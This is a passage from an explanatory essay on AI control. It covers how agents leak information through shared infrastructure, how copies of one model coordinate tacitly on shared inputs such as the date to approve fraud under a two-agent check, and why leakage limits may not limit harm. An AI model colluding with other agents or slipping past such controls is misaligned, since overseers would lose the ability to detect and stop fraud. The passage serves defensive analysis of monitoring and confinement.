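If B needs something from the secret side, the company can limit how much information B receives. Suppose the software lets A pass B one of four fixed values and closes every other route. Even if B's requests could carry 60 bits, they can reveal at most 2 bits about the memo, because that value is all B knows about it.

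It is easy to overlook stores that agents can use as channels. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through shared internal infrastructure.

### Acting alike without a message

Closing every channel between two agents does not make them independent. Suppose a company releases a payment only if two agents approve it, so that a misaligned agent can't steal money alone. Both agents are copies of one model, running on separate machines with no shared storage. If the model approves fraudulent payments only on the last day of each quarter, both copies will approve them that day without communicating.

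No information passes between the copies. If the company changed what one of them had read, the other would behave the same way, so noninterference holds in both directions and the leakage is 0 bits. But the fraud gets through four times a year. If each agent instead independently approved fraud on a random 1% of days, both would approve it on the same day about once in 27 years.

Two copies of a model can coordinate by acting on a public input they share, such as the date, and each can still pass a noninterference check. The check only compares runs with the same public inputs, so it never compares the last day of a quarter with any other day. The copies can also fail in the same way without a plan. If training left the model unable to recognise a certain kind of fraud, both copies will miss it.

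### How well do models coordinate without communicating?

People who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point or Schelling point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same, using 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. The options in one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

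The models answered under three instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner would pick, or coordinate with a partner who is trying to match. They could not communicate. The researchers tested more than 20 models and ran each question 90 times, using three random orders of the options.

They scored agreement by the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If m_j of n players choose option j, this chance is

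    CI = sum over j of m_j × (m_j − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

For example, if six of ten players choose one option and four choose another, CI is (30 + 12) / 90, or about 47%. Multiplying CI by the number of options gives a normalized score, which averages about 1 when players choose at random. With five options, perfect agreement scores 5. The table gives average scores for three Llama models and two Qwen models, pooled by family.

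| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

On a question with five options, a score of 2.24 means two players match about 45% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The models agreed almost as often when they had no reason to match as when they were trying to. People agreed much less when they just picked what they liked. For a company that relies on two agents to check each other, this agreement by default may matter more than the models' skill at coordinating.

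Models from the same family agreed with each other more than a mixed group did. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly did better than the pooled models on the Nottingham questions, except under the "pick" instruction. Using unrelated models as checkers should therefore help, though it probably won't make the checkers independent.

Shared context can raise agreement sharply. When the prompt placed the models in Nottingham and told them to choose as a local would, the score on the question about days and times rose to 4.74 out of 5. At that score, two players would match about 95% of the time. The added text contained no secret and no instruction about which option to choose.

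The models also failed in ways that a defender could use. On a question about four US states and Ontario, they tended to choose the first option. Giving each agent the options in a different random order would disrupt a convention based on position, but not one based on content, such as choosing Ontario because it is the only option outside the United States. More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first item in a shuffled list.

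None of the agents in these experiments had a secret to pass on, and most of the models are now old. Matching on one option is also easier than agreeing on a code. To signal the board's decision through four websites, a sender and receiver must settle on one of 24 ways to pair decisions with sites. Shared training could make one pairing stand out, and in the September 2026 experiment a receiving model recovered a four-valued secret almost every time. The counting bound assumes that the observer knows the code, so better coordination can bring agents closer to the bound but not past it.

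### The strategic confinement problem

Lampson's confined service was a fixed program. Schroeder de Witt argues that when the service and its owner are both learning agents that reason about each other, limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm.

A file may contain a short, damaging fact, such as whether a borrower is likely to default. If both agents know that this fact matters most, they don't have to use the channel to agree on what to send. They only have to send the answer, which may take a single bit. A company that cuts the channel from 100 bits to 2 may therefore prevent almost none of the harm.

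According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if the company can also show at least one of these:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents don't share enough background to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

A company can rarely show the first for a capable model, and the experiments on tacit coordination cast some doubt on the second. Those experiments tested agreement on a list of options, though, not on which fact in a file would do the most damage.

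The third reduces the harm but does not remove it. Suppose a yes-or-no fact is equally likely to go either way, so its entropy is 1 bit, and the company cuts the channel to half a bit. The channel is now below the entropy, but by the min-entropy measure, an observer's chance of guessing right could still rise from 50% to about 71%.

One objection is that this is only compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook. Schroeder de Witt agrees that it is compression but says the danger lies in what the agents choose to keep. The hostile vendor of a tax program could also have written it to leak the most valuable fact. But the vendor had to decide in advance what to look for, while an agent can read the file before deciding.

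### What a defender who counts channels would reply

Quantitative information flow theory already allows for an observer who wants only the most valuable fact. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) measures a leak by what the observer gains from it, including from guessing a single property of the secret. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this work but objects that the analyst has to specify the gain beforehand, while strategic agents choose their own target. The "miracle" theorem described earlier largely answers that objection because it holds for every non-negative payoff. A leak of at most k bits, by the min-entropy measure, multiplies the observer's expected payoff by at most 2^k, whichever fact the agents pick.

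Suppose an outsider earns $1 million for correctly guessing which of four equally likely decisions the board made, and nothing for a wrong guess. Without a leak, the expected payoff is $250,000. A leak of a tenth of a bit can raise it to at most $268,000, a leak of one bit to at most $500,000, and a leak of two bits to at most $1 million.

If a wrong guess loses money, the outsider may prefer to do nothing without the leak. The expected payoff then starts at zero, and multiplying zero says nothing about the harm. The defender can fix this by adding a constant to every payoff so that none is negative. If D is the difference between the best and worst payoffs, the theorem then gives

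    increase in expected payoff ≤ (2^k − 1) × D

If the possible gain or loss is $1 million, D is $2 million. A limit of 0.01 bits keeps the increase below about $14,000. A limit of one bit gives no protection, because the formula then allows an increase of $2 million, the full value of D.

Schroeder de Witt is therefore right that a leakage limit of one bit or more does not limit harm when a short fact is valuable. But his claim is too broad, because a limit of a small enough fraction of a bit does limit harm, as long as the company can put a ceiling on the damage. Such a low limit is hard to achieve when an agent chooses even one public action after reading the secret.

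Schroeder de Witt also says that reducing capacity cannot bring leakage to zero while the system remains useful, which is too strong as a general rule. The briefing agent is still useful when it makes its web look-ups before it opens the memo, and those look-ups leak nothing.

The counting defender can do less about coordination that involves no secret. A message that means "act now" may not depend on anything confidential, so a confidentiality label would let it through. The company can cover such messages by limiting everything one agent can send another, whatever its label. But the formula limits only how much the channel adds to what the agents could achieve without it. The two copies that approve fraud on the last day of the quarter send each other nothing, so k is already zero and limiting their messages wouldn't stop them.
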